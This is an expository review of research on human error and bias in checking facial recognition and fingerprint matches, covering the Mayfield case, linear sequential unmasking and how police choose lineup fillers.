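In the 2012 fingerprint study by Dror and colleagues, examiners favoured whichever print was at the top of the list. The researchers put 3,680 candidate lists, averaging 15 prints each, into the normal casework of 23 examiners. Some lists contained the matching print, which the researchers placed at or near the top or bottom. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners sometimes wrongly identified a print near the top even when the matching print was further down.

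*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), the research report on this work, adds that a print's position in the list mattered most when examiners spent little time on a comparison. The similarity scores of the matching prints made no difference. So scores did not change final decisions in either the face or the fingerprint experiments, but rank did in the fingerprint study. One plausible reason is that rank affects where an examiner looks first and for how long. When a fingerprint search succeeds, the match is usually the first candidate, so concentrating on the top of the list works well in ordinary cases but badly when the top print is a close non-match.

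### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer who starts accepting more false matches may have become worse at telling faces apart or more willing to say "match". Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each pair of faces gives the reviewer some feeling of resemblance, which is stronger on average when both pictures show the same person. The reviewer says "match" whenever the feeling passes a personal cut-off.

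Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the feelings for right and wrong candidates are. The criterion, written c, measures where the cut-off lies. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to say "match", and a negative c means that the reviewer says it readily. Both come from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The table applies the formulas to an imaginary reviewer, whose false alarms nearly double for two different reasons.

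| Imaginary reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Equally skilled, but readier to say "match" | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Less skilled, with no change in readiness | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

Readers need the hit rate as well as the false alarm rate to distinguish the last two rows, because a reviewer who becomes more willing to say "match" accepts more of both the right and the wrong candidates.

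Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, used this method to test how a displayed verdict affects a reviewer. They analysed the answers of 343 volunteers, each of whom judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer for some volunteers and to a human for the rest. The questionnaire had two versions with opposite labels, so every pair appeared with both.

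| Label on the pair | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The differences in sensitivity were within the margin of error, but the criterion clearly differed between the two labels. The volunteers could still tell faces apart about as well as before, but a "same person" label made them more willing to accept a pair as a match. In an earlier experiment, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), Fysh and Bindemann found that people were more accurate with correct labels and less accurate with incorrect ones. They suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. The new result counts against that explanation, because sensitivity should have fallen if this were the main cause.

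The label swayed volunteers almost equally whether it was attributed to a computer or a person. Changing it from "different people" to "same person" raised the false alarm rate by 8.7 percentage points when the source was a computer and by 8.3 points when it was a person, even though 18 per cent of volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone and only 8 per cent distrusted a computer's. The apparent automation bias may therefore be a more general tendency to go along with an earlier verdict. If so, showing a reviewer a colleague's opinion would be as risky as showing them the software's.

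The average shift was a modest 0.39 of a step on a seven-step scale of certainty. Around the middle of the scale, though, the shift was a full step, enough to turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person".

Labels have more influence when the faces are harder to see. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022), 101 volunteers judged labelled pairs of faces, about half of them with a digital mask over one face. Without masks, the false alarm rate was 21 per cent for pairs labelled "same person" and 16 per cent for pairs labelled "different people". With masks, the rates were 33 and 13 per cent. Masks also lowered accuracy from about 80 per cent to between 63 and 70 per cent, but people remained just as confident in their answers. In a further experiment with masked faces, telling volunteers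 how often the algorithm was right reminded them that it could be wrong and reduced the labels' extra influence. Similar conditions occur in practice, as in the search that led to Christopher Gatlin's arrest, which used a blurry picture of a man in a surgical mask.

### Help from an accurate system

A good facial recognition system is wrong much less often than random labels, which are wrong half the time, so following it should usually help. Carragher and Hancock showed in five experiments published in 2023 that it does help, but not as much as it could, and later researchers have repeated the result with different faces and systems.

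*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) had 160 people judge 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with a system's verdict beneath them. The researchers based the verdicts on a real neural network, added a few errors so that the system was right 95 per cent of the time, and told participants so. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) used a similar system but showed each pair for only two, five or ten seconds. Its 129 participants answered first, then learned the system's answer and could change their own. The table compares these experiments with results for 101 people from the 2023 work.

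| Experiment | People alone | People with the system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, 2023 | 75.8% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and colleagues | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Hua and colleagues | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

On average, people did better with the system's help in every experiment, but they would have done better still by copying its answers. At the 2024 rates, a system judging 1,000 pairs would make 50 mistakes, and an average person using it would make 87. People accepted some of the system's errors and overruled it in some cases where it was right.

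Participants seemed to expect this. Those in the 2024 experiment knew that the system was right 95 per cent of the time, but on average they predicted that they would score only 81.5 per cent with its help. Their confidence in their own ability was unrelated to how well they did. People who said they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points with its help, compared with 6.25 for people who didn't. But trust helped because the system was nearly always right, so this result is little guide to how trusting people would cope with a system that often erred.

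These averages don't show how well people caught the system's errors. On the pairs that the system got wrong, Hua and colleagues found that people became less accurate after seeing its answer. Their accuracy fell by about 45 per cent of its starting level when they had seen the faces for two or five seconds, and by 31 per cent when they had seen them for ten. The difference between viewing times was not statistically significant, but the experiment included only two system errors at each viewing time, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

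Time pressure made people change their answers more often. They did so on 17.7 per cent of pairs after a two-second look and on 14.8 per cent after ten seconds, probably because their first answers were worse after the shorter look and so differed more often from the system's.

Whether people switched to the system's answer depended much more on their own confidence than on whether the system was right. When their first answer was a guess, they switched on 30 per cent of the face pairs the system got right and 33 per cent of those it got wrong. When they were certain, the figure was 6.7 per cent in both cases. These percentages include pairs on which the person already agreed with the system, so they understate how often people switched when they disagreed with it. The faces had disappeared by the time the system's answer came up. A reviewer can look again, and so might resist bad advice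 better.

People still made mistakes when they could see the answers of a system that made none. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) tested 110 Londoners on 160 pairs of faces. They judged each pair first without the system's answer and then with it. Only 16 of the pairs showed different people, which is closer to real identity checks than an even split. The researchers told participants that the system had been more than 99.9 per cent accurate in earlier tests, and it was right about every pair in this one, but no participant matched its accuracy, even after seeing its answers.

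About half the participants saw the system's similarity score, and the others saw only "match" or "mismatch". The groups had the same sensitivity, but the group without scores was more inclined to say "match". People in that group also changed their confidence by about the same amount whether the pair was easy or borderline for the system, while people with scores were more cautious about borderline pairs. Scores misled the participants in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment because they were random. A genuine score carries information, which the reviewer loses if the score is hidden.

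It is less clear that the bare verdicts made people so ready to say "match". A separate group of 111 people saw no system answers and were about equally ready to say it. They may all have been responding to how often the pairs matched, which was nine times in ten. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about a quarter of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of the mismatches when only a tenth of the pairs were. A reviewer who mostly sees correct candidates may come to expect them, whether or not the screen shows a machine's verdict.

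### Errors with no verdict on the screen

The most direct way to measure how hard the task itself is is to give reviewers only the faces that software selects. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) did this with Australian passport photographs in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They used commercial software to search a database of more than a million photographs for the eight faces most like each applicant. In half the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. They then shuffled the faces and showed them without scores. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that none of the faces matched.

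Passport staff who checked such lists as part of their jobs were right 48.1 per cent of the time, and students and members of the public 47.6 per cent. Someone who answered "not there" to every list would have scored 50 per cent. Seven specialist facial examiners did much better, at 69.1 per cent. They picked the wrong face less often than the other groups but were just as likely to answer "not there" when the applicant was there. Length of service made no difference to accuracy in either group of staff.

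Ageing caused some of these errors, since the two photographs of an adult applicant were almost ten years apart on average. But ageing can't explain the errors on lists that didn't include the applicant. In an older experiment with ten-face sets from a much smaller collection, people made errors about 30 per cent of the time. White and colleagues conclude that searching a huge database makes the reviewer's job harder, because it finds strangers who look much more alike.

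People also make mistakes when the faces are less carefully selected. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers working without software compared people standing in front of them with photographs on identity cards, and accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed someone else.

The clearest evidence that better software leaves errors that are harder for people to catch comes from *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 801 people. The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on good-quality portraits of 2,087 people and collected pairs of strangers that each algorithm would wrongly match. They sorted these false matches into three bands by the strictest threshold each pair could pass, then took the highest-scoring pairs from each band. At the loosest threshold,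 an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 1,000, and at the strictest, one in a million.

Each of the 801 untrained reviewers then judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine showing different people and three showing the same person. They saw no verdict or score, and they accepted 67 per cent of the true matches. The middle false alarm rate in the table is calculated from the published d′ and c.

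| How often the algorithm wrongly matches strangers this alike | Reviewers' false alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

Sensitivity fell sharply in the last band, unlike in the experiment with labels, where only the criterion clearly moved. The criterion c also fell here, but with one hit rate for the whole table, the formula makes c fall whenever false alarms rise. The fall therefore doesn't show that reviewers relaxed their standards. They had no way of knowing when to do so, because pairs from all three bands appeared in random order.

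A stricter threshold still reduces total errors, because it removes false matches faster than reviewers get worse at spotting them. Suppose an algorithm compares a million pairs of strangers. At the loosest threshold it produces 1,000 false matches, and at the rates in the table reviewers would accept roughly 90 of them. At a threshold of 1 in 100,000 it produces ten, and reviewers would accept about two.

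Police searches usually return the harder faces without a threshold to remove false matches. In a database of a million strangers, the closest wrong face will typically be about a one-in-a-million resemblance, at or beyond the edge of the hardest band. Police images are also usually worse than the portraits in the experiment. But a trained examiner would probably catch more errors than these reviewers did.

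Reviewers found some algorithms' errors harder to catch than others', even though the algorithms were similarly accurate. In the hardest band, the published figures imply false alarm rates of about 17 per cent for two algorithms, 24 per cent for another and 29 per cent for the worst. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider how easily people can catch an algorithm's errors, as well as how many it makes. That seems sensible, but each algorithm contributed only three pairs to each band, so one unusually convincing pair of lookalikes could account for much of the difference.

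One possible reason for the variation is that people and software partly agree about which faces are alike. Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between people's similarity ratings and the software's for pairs showing the same person. If the agreement were perfect, a reviewer could rarely catch the software's mistakes. People should be able to spot more of an algorithm's errors when it relies less on the features they notice.

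### Which errors blinding can remove

Blinding a reviewer means withholding the machine's verdict, score and ranking, along with irrelevant facts about the candidate. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, volunteers wrongly accepted 25 out of 100 pairs of strangers when the label said "same person" and 19 when there was no label, which suggests that blinding would have prevented about six of the 25 errors. In the experiment by Barragan and colleagues, the rates for unmasked faces were 21 and 14 per cent, so blinding would have prevented about a third of the errors. The benefit may be greater for blurred or covered faces, which are common in police work, but no group in that experiment judged masked faces without a label.

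Most of the errors in these experiments would therefore have happened anyway. Blinding should stop a random criminal record from singling out one candidate, and shuffling a list should stop candidates from gaining an advantage by being at the top, but neither makes two strangers look less alike. The passport staff and the reviewers of false matches were already blind to the software's verdict, and they still made many mistakes. Hiding the verdict also doesn't reduce the expectation that builds up when almost every candidate is right.

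Withholding the system's answer from a reviewer also removes the help that an accurate system provides, which was worth 9 to 14 percentage points in the experiments on assisted matching. This is a loss for an organisation that only wants the most accurate final answer. It matters less to one that wants the reviewer to check the system, because a reviewer who has adopted the system's answer can't independently support it.

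One-to-one review can't be fully blind. An agency can remove the score, the rank and the criminal record from the screen, but a reviewer who understands how the search works will still know that the one face shown is the software's answer.

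## Controlling what the reviewer sees and when

A reviewer has to see the candidate eventually, so no procedure can hide everything that might sway the judgement. But the organiser can withhold some information permanently and delay the rest until the reviewer has written down a first opinion. The FBI's mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield in 2004 shows why the order matters.

### How the FBI matched the wrong fingerprint

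Bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in March 2004. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked for help identifying them. The FBI searched its database for one of the prints and got 20 candidate matches. The database included Mayfield but not Ouhnane Daoud, who had left the print. The fullest account of what followed is the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

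Fingerprint examiners look for points where a ridge ends or splits in two. An FBI examiner named Green marked seven such points on the Madrid print for the computer search. He had not yet seen Mayfield's print, so he based the markings on the Madrid print alone. After comparing the two prints, he reinterpreted five of the seven points, changing the type of four and the position of one, so that they agreed better with Mayfield's. Daoud's prints later showed that Green had been right the first time about four of the five.

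Green eventually charted 15 points of agreement. Ten were real features of the Madrid print, and Mayfield's finger happened to have an arrangement that was unusually similar for a non-match. The other five did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were blurred or ambiguous places in the Madrid print, and none was among the seven points Green had marked at the start. The Office of the Inspector General describes this as "circular reasoning", in which an examiner finds features in the unclear print because the clear one has suggested them.

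The examiners treated even smaller details, such as pores, in the same way. Green looked for usable details of this size only after he had begun the comparison, and none of those he relied on matched anything on Daoud's finger. The examiners also explained away differences. The whole upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's, so they attributed it to a second touch by another finger or another person.

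The Office of the Inspector General found that when the examiners made the identification, they did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist, though many later accounts blame this knowledge for the error. They did know it by mid-April, when Spanish police reported that the prints did not match. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been a different sort of person. The Office also rejected the idea that the examiners had trusted the search software too much, since Green had searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without identifying anybody.

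Hiding Mayfield's biography or the software's ranking would therefore probably not have prevented the original mistake. Green needed to commit to a reading of the Madrid print before he saw Mayfield's. FBI rules did not make him record one, and his seven markings survive only because the software required them as input. He told investigators that he normally ignored such markings once he began comparing prints. The Office recommended that examiners document what they see in a crime-scene print before they compare it with anyone's.

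### Recording the unknown item first

In 2008 Krane and colleagues had proposed a procedure for DNA evidence called sequential unmasking. The examiner analyses and documents the crime-scene sample first, and only then sees the suspect's. The examiner may revise the first analysis afterwards without limit, as long as the changes are on record. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, considered this too permissive, because documenting a biased change makes the change visible but no less biased. Their stricter version, linear sequential unmasking, has four steps:

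1. Examine the unknown item alone and record its usable features.
2. State a level of confidence in each feature, for example with green, yellow and red marks.
3. Open the comparison item.
4. Compare the two, documenting every change to the first record and keeping within limits set in advance.

"Linear" means that the reasoning runs in one direction, from the evidence to the suspect. Dror and colleagues suggest several possible limits on revising features. A laboratory could cap the proportion of features that an examiner may change, or allow additions but no deletions. It could also base the rule on confidence, so that an examiner may revise a feature they were unsure of fairly freely but needs a blind review by a colleague to revise one they were sure of.

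These limits would have affected Green's markings differently. A cap might have stopped him from changing five of the seven points. A rule permitting only additions would have protected those seven points but allowed the five imaginary ones, which were all additions. A complete ban on changes would have blocked the one change of his five that was right. The confidence rule seems the most sensible of the three, but it relies on examiners to judge their own certainty honestly and accurately.

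Stating confidence early also shows which features are doubtful before any suspect is involved. Dror and colleagues suggest that if most of them are, several examiners should assess the item independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the comparison item.

### What to withhold and what to delay

An examiner needs to see the suspect's fingerprint, even though it may bias their reading of the other print. A confession is also biasing, but the examiner doesn't need it. In 2021 Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version of linear sequential unmasking that deals with both kinds of information and covers work without side-by-side comparisons, such as autopsies. They write in the abstract, quoted in an announcement from the American forensic research centre CSAFE, that experts should form a first impression from the raw evidence "devoid of any reference material or context,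 even if relevant".

The expert or the laboratory then rates all other information on three criteria. Biasing power is how strongly the information inclines someone towards a particular conclusion. Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on who is reading it. Relevance is how essential it is to the task. Information that is less biasing, more objective and more relevant comes earlier.

Many forensic scientists judge relevance by a definition from the National Commission on Forensic Science, a former US advisory body. As CSAFE quotes it, information is task-relevant if a competent analyst, correctly applying an accepted method, needs it to answer the question at hand from the physical evidence supplied. For someone comparing faces, the date of a photograph is task-relevant because it indicates how much ageing to expect, but a criminal record is not, because it has no bearing on whether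 two pictures show the same face.

*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns the three tests into a worksheet. The user names a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each test, explains the ratings and writes down how to limit any harm. High ratings are bad, so the scales in effect measure biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance. The table gives some of the paper's suggested ratings for fingerprint work, with the treatment that follows from them.

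| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crime-scene print | 1 | 3 | 1 | Show first |
| The suspect's print | 4 | 4 | 1 | Delay until the examiner has recorded the first print |
| Ranks and scores from a database search | 4 | 4 | 3 | Delay until the examiner has made a first decision |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 | Withhold |
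| The suspect's background | 4 | 4 | 5 | Withhold |
| A confession | 5 | 3 | 5 | Withhold |

The ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements. The worksheet has no formula for combining them, and Quigley-McBride and colleagues leave each laboratory to decide whether a rating above some level should rule information out. Two laboratories could therefore treat the same fact differently, though each would have recorded its reasons.

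Examiners can't apply the worksheet to their own cases without reading the information that it might tell them to avoid. A case manager solves this problem by reading the file, dealing with the police and passing on only what the examiner needs at each stage. For fingerprint searches, Quigley-McBride and colleagues propose that a second analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates. The examiner would decide before seeing the ranks and scores, and would have to document and justify any later change to that decision.

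The arrangement needs at least two people. In several of the wrongful arrests, a single detective knew the facts of the case and also judged the match. A small police department might have to send its comparisons to another agency and instruct it to judge from the pictures alone.

### A facial recognition search in this order

Stewart and Kukucka report that some fingerprint examiners already want "to remove the score and shuffle the candidate list", and the same could be done in face searches. The case manager runs the search. The reviewer first receives only the unedited probe image, because they might otherwise describe eyes or a chin that an officer had pasted in. The reviewer lists the features clear enough to use, says how certain each one is, and notes what the picture doesn't show.

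The case manager then supplies the candidates in random order, without names, criminal records, scores or ranks. The reviewer accepts one or none and gives reasons, and sees the scores only after that decision is on file. A log of an imaginary search might look like this:

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:05, probe image | One still from a shop camera, unedited. Right side of the face towards the camera, cap over the hairline. No details of the crime supplied. |
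| 10:20, usable features | Right earlobe joined to the cheek (certain). Bend in the nose (fairly sure). Dark spot on the right cheek, either a mole or a flaw in the video (unsure). Hair, forehead and left ear not visible. |
| 10:25, candidates opened | Eight faces labelled A to H, in random order, with the date of each photograph. |
| 10:50, change to the features | Dark spot changed from "unsure" to "mole" after opening F, who has a mole there. |
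| 11:00, first decision | F is a possible match on earlobe and nose. All others excluded, seven of them on the earlobe. Moderate confidence. |
| 11:10, scores opened | C ranked first with 0.90. F ranked fourth with 0.71. |
| 11:25, revision | Looked at C again. The earlobe hangs free, so the exclusion stands. No change to the decision. |

The change at 10:50 is the kind that Green made. The log lets a supervisor see that the reviewer called the spot a mole only after looking at F. The supervisor can then give the mole little weight, though it might otherwise look like the best evidence against F. The log also shows that the reviewer disagreed with the software's first choice before knowing what that choice was.

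The examiner who chose Robert Williams from the Detroit list did so because of his lips and the growth pattern of his facial hair. Under this procedure, a record made before the examiner saw Williams would have shown whether either feature was clear in the dark still. In Christopher Gatlin's case, the attacker's hood and mask would have left so few usable features to list that a reviewer could reasonably have stopped there.

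Shuffling slows the review because the reviewer can no longer start with the most likely face. A shuffled list of 200 faces would take hours to examine properly, so an agency that adopted shuffling would probably have to shorten its lists.

### How much context changes experts' conclusions

Dror and Charlton's 2006 experiment with confessions and alibis is famous but small. According to the literature review in *A biased opinion* (Stevenage and Bennett, 2017), six fingerprint experts each received such information about four pairs of prints. Three of the six changed a decision to fit it, and the 17 per cent of judgements that changed is about four out of 24. Experts are also somewhat inconsistent without any new information. In a separate study that Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite, examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10 per cent of the time.

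A second experiment from 2006 had a more dramatic result with even fewer people. Dror, Charlton and Péron gave five experts a pair of prints that the experts had previously called a match, but told them it was the pair from the Mayfield case. Four of the five changed their conclusion, three to "inconclusive" and one to "not a match". According to a US Justice Department summary, *Does Contextual Information Affect Expert Opinions?* (2006), this was the first such study under real working conditions. But telling experts that the FBI got a comparison wrong is a much stronger hint than an ordinary case file contains.

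In 2008, Hall and Player tested a much larger group of 70 experts and found no effect. The experts judged a print as part of either a forgery case or a murder case, and their decisions were about the same in both, although they felt the details had influenced them. Critics replied that some of the experts may not have noticed the context or may have discussed the test with each other. The context was also weaker than a confession, because the seriousness of a crime isn't evidence of whether this suspect committed it.

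Some of the effect appears to be a shift in the reviewer's criterion for declaring a match. Searston, Tangen and Eva found in 2015 that students said "match" more readily when the crime was more serious but were no worse at telling fingerprints apart, much like the volunteers who saw labels on pairs of faces. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) also concludes that the context effects known from fingerprints extend to decisions about faces.

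Some direct evidence supports examining the unknown item alone. *A biased opinion* describes a 2011 study in which examiners marked fewer features on a crime-scene print when a comparison print lay beside it than when they saw it alone. This shows that the comparison print changes how examiners read the crime-scene print, though a higher count isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Whether a later disclosure does less harm

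It is less certain that changing the order improves the final answer. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, defend an experiment in which 308 lay people used a standard scoring tool to judge how likely a fictitious offender was to commit another crime. One group saw only the facts the tool required, another also saw irrelevant facts before using it, and the third saw them afterwards. The irrelevant facts biased the final judgements equally whether people saw them before or after using the tool.

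Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who each helped develop the expanded method or its worksheet, objected that the method calls for leaving irrelevant facts out, not for showing them late. They also pointed out that the participants learned the correct score from the tool, which working experts never do. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that psychologists who assess offenders often have no agreed list of relevant facts, so in practice they see irrelevant ones. Oberlader and Verschuere had supplied the correct score so that all participants would start from the same point.

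The objection about irrelevant facts is fair, and the experiment does not test the whole method. But the result is more instructive for other kinds of review because the participants could see a correct score, and irrelevant facts still moved them away from it. A face reviewer who sees a criminal record after making a sound decision could also move away from it, which is a reason never to show the record and to preserve the first decision whatever happens later.

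*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (2022) reports an experiment on deaths from a single gunshot wound that supports the same conclusion. Participants who had first judged the death from the autopsy changed their judgment to fit the circumstances, and the order in which they saw the evidence made little difference. They may have been right to change it, because such a wound often reveals little about whether the death was a suicide or a homicide. The researchers suggest that order matters least when the physical evidence either settles the question or contributes very little. A blurred probe image also contributes little, so a reviewer who starts with one may rely heavily on whatever comes next.

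Neither experiment involved comparing fingerprints or faces, and neither tested the limits on revision that Dror and colleagues recommend. The case for linear sequential unmasking in those fields still rests mostly on evidence that context does harm and on errors such as Green's. Even if the procedure doesn't make reviewers more accurate, it leaves a record that other people can use to judge how much a conclusion depends on later information.

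### The case for using all the information

Some forensic scientists think withholding context is a mistake. They argue that an examiner who uses context should be right more often than one who ignores it, because confessions are usually true, DNA results are very reliable, and a high similarity score from good software is strong evidence. In *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, Gebharter and Sikorski (2026) name Butt, Curley and Elaad among those who have raised such concerns. Gebharter and Sikorski favour withholding irrelevant context, but accept that using it can sometimes make an analysis more reliable.

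*A biased opinion* reports an experiment with 48 students whom the researchers had trained to compare fingerprints. The students also saw the supposed result of a DNA test in each case. When the task was hard, correct DNA results improved accuracy where the students were doing badly, and misleading results reduced it where they were doing well. So context helps if it is right, but a fingerprint examiner has no way of checking a DNA test.

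One reply to the objection is that an examiner can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose an examiner declares a match because the suspect has confessed. The answer will be correct if the confession is true, even though the prints contributed nothing to it. But if the confession is false, the mistaken match will appear to confirm it.

The other reply concerns whoever combines the evidence afterwards. Gebharter and Sikorski imagine a fingerprint analyst who leans slightly towards a match, hears that a DNA test was negative and reports "no match". The court then has two results in the suspect's favour, although the second is partly a copy of the first. If the suspect is guilty, the court may acquit, whereas conflicting results would have led it to ask for more evidence. Taking the DNA result into account made the analyst's report more reliable but the court's decision worse.

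The same thing can happen with a similarity score. Suppose a candidate with a one-in-ten chance of being right gets a high score, which right candidates get 20 times as often as wrong ones. A reviewer who works blind says "match" five times as often for right candidates as for wrong ones. If the software and the reviewer err independently, the high score and a "match" together raise the chance to 92 per cent. If the reviewer has seen the score and follows it, the chance stays at 69 per cent, the figure from the score alone. A detective who doesn't know that the reviewer followed the score will still believe the higher figure. Even 92 per cent is too high for real searches, because people and software tend to find the same faces alike.

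It is difficult to write a rule that excludes all such information and nothing else. The National Commission's technical version allows an expert who is examining evidence E for a hypothesis H to consider additional information I only if

Pr(E | H, I) ≠ Pr(E | H)

or the same inequality holds when "H is false" replaces H. The information must therefore change how likely the evidence would be on at least one of the two assumptions. A photograph's age passes this test, because two pictures of one person are likely to differ more if ten years separate them. A confession fails it. But a similarity score seems to pass, because the software calculates it from the same two pictures that the reviewer is comparing, and a detective could still count it twice. Gebharter and Sikorski show that the formula fails to prevent double counting in some situations, and they propose versions that take account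 of what causes what.

Delaying the score avoids the choice between using it and discarding it. The log then holds two opinions from the reviewer, one formed before seeing the score and one formed after. A detective who wants to combine the reviewer's opinion with the software's result should use the first, because the second already takes the score into account. Someone who needs only a single best answer can use the second, as long as they don't add the score to it again.

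### Where the method is in use

The FBI Laboratory has moved towards this way of working. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) quotes a statement that the laboratory's "increased focus on a linear approach" was partly a response to the Inspector General's findings about circular reasoning. Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a growing number of forensic laboratories used linear sequential unmasking, but that few had published how they did it. This makes it hard to know whether laboratories limit revisions or only require examiners to record them.

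Standards bodies have endorsed the method's principle more clearly than its details. The National Commission held that forensic scientists should rely only on task-relevant information, and Gebharter and Sikorski report that the field now widely treats this as the gold standard. The principle is harder to apply at crime scenes. Dror and Kukucka want investigators to look at the scene before anyone tells them what supposedly happened there, but *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a research review, finds it unclear how police could arrange this.

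## Building and running a fair lineup

One-to-one review reveals which face is the suspect's, however carefully an agency controls what the reviewer knows. A lineup can hide this, but only if nothing else about the set identifies the suspect. In 1986 a woman described her attacker as a white man with reddish-blonde, afro-style hair and a full beard. Police put Leonard Callace, who had straight hair and a full beard, in a lineup with five men who had moustaches but no beards. She picked Callace, and he spent six years in prison before DNA evidence showed he was not the attacker. Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016) recount the case in *Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects*.

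The American Psychology-Law Society publishes influential rules for preventing such mistakes. Wells and colleagues drew up four in 1998, covering the choice of fillers, the warning to the witness, the use of an administrator who does not know which person is the suspect, and a record of the witness's confidence. The society added five more in 2020 (summarised in a press release on Newswise, 2020). Police should interview witnesses early and on video, write down their evidence against a suspect before any lineup, prefer lineups to showups, film the whole procedure, and avoid showing the same suspect to the same witness twice. Psychologists wrote these rules for people who rely on memory, so some need changing for a reviewer who compares images.

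### Matching fillers to the description or to the suspect

Police can choose fillers who fit the witness's description of the culprit or who look like the suspect. American police more often choose fillers for their resemblance to the suspect, and as many as a third of departments want that resemblance to be as close as possible. The National Academies prefer fillers who fit the description, because it reflects what the witness remembers.

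Colloff, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups*, explain the advantage with a simple model. In it, a face has 20 features, each with five possible versions, and the witness's description mentions five of the features. A filler who fits the description shares those five with the culprit and, by chance, about three of the other 15, or about eight in total. A guilty suspect shares all 20. If police look for fillers who also resemble the guilty suspect in other ways, a filler might share 13 features, and the culprit becomes harder to pick out. But if the suspect is innocent, fillers who look like him are no more like the culprit than other fillers, so the extra resemblance does not protect him.

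To test this, the researchers showed 10,559 people a video of a man stealing a laptop, then a lineup of six. Every filler fitted a general description of the thief, but some fillers looked more like the suspect than others. A companion experiment with 9,173 people varied how much the fillers looked like the thief, even in lineups where the suspect was innocent. The table combines each experiment's results with those of its repetitions.

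| Fillers' resemblance | Matched to suspect: thief picked | Matched to suspect: innocent suspect picked | Matched to thief: thief picked | Matched to thief: innocent suspect picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64% | 5% | 62% | 10% |
| Medium | 61% | 5% | 59% | 5% |
| High | 52% | 5% | 49% | 3% |

Fillers who closely resembled the suspect reduced correct identifications by 12 percentage points and did not protect innocent suspects. Fillers who closely resembled the thief also reduced correct identifications, but they cut mistaken ones from 10 to 3 per cent, and witnesses became better overall at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

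Fillers can be too different from the suspect, as they were in Callace's lineup. Colloff, Wade and Strange tested this with a culprit who had a distinctive feature, such as a black eye, that the innocent suspect shared. When none of the fillers had it, witnesses picked both guilty and innocent suspects more often and were worse at telling them apart. One explanation is that witnesses ignore a feature everyone in the lineup shares and concentrate on the rest of the face. If only the suspect had the feature, they would rely on it, although it can't separate a guilty suspect from an innocent one.

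Fillers can also be too similar to the suspect. In *Lineup fairness* (Carlson, Jones and colleagues, 2019), 100 students saw lineups of computer-drawn faces that were identical except for one, two or three features. Accuracy was worst when only one feature varied. In another experiment, with real faces, witnesses were more accurate when the fillers matched the description than when they matched the suspect, but Carlson and colleagues note that this advantage has shrunk over the years in published research. According to the 2020 recommendations, researchers have not yet established the best level of similarity.

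Police increasingly use face-matching software to find fillers, a practice Bergold and Heaton (2018) studied in *Does filler database size influence identification accuracy?* According to the National Academies, fillers chosen from very large databases tend to look more like the suspect, so witnesses pick fillers more often and accuracy falls.

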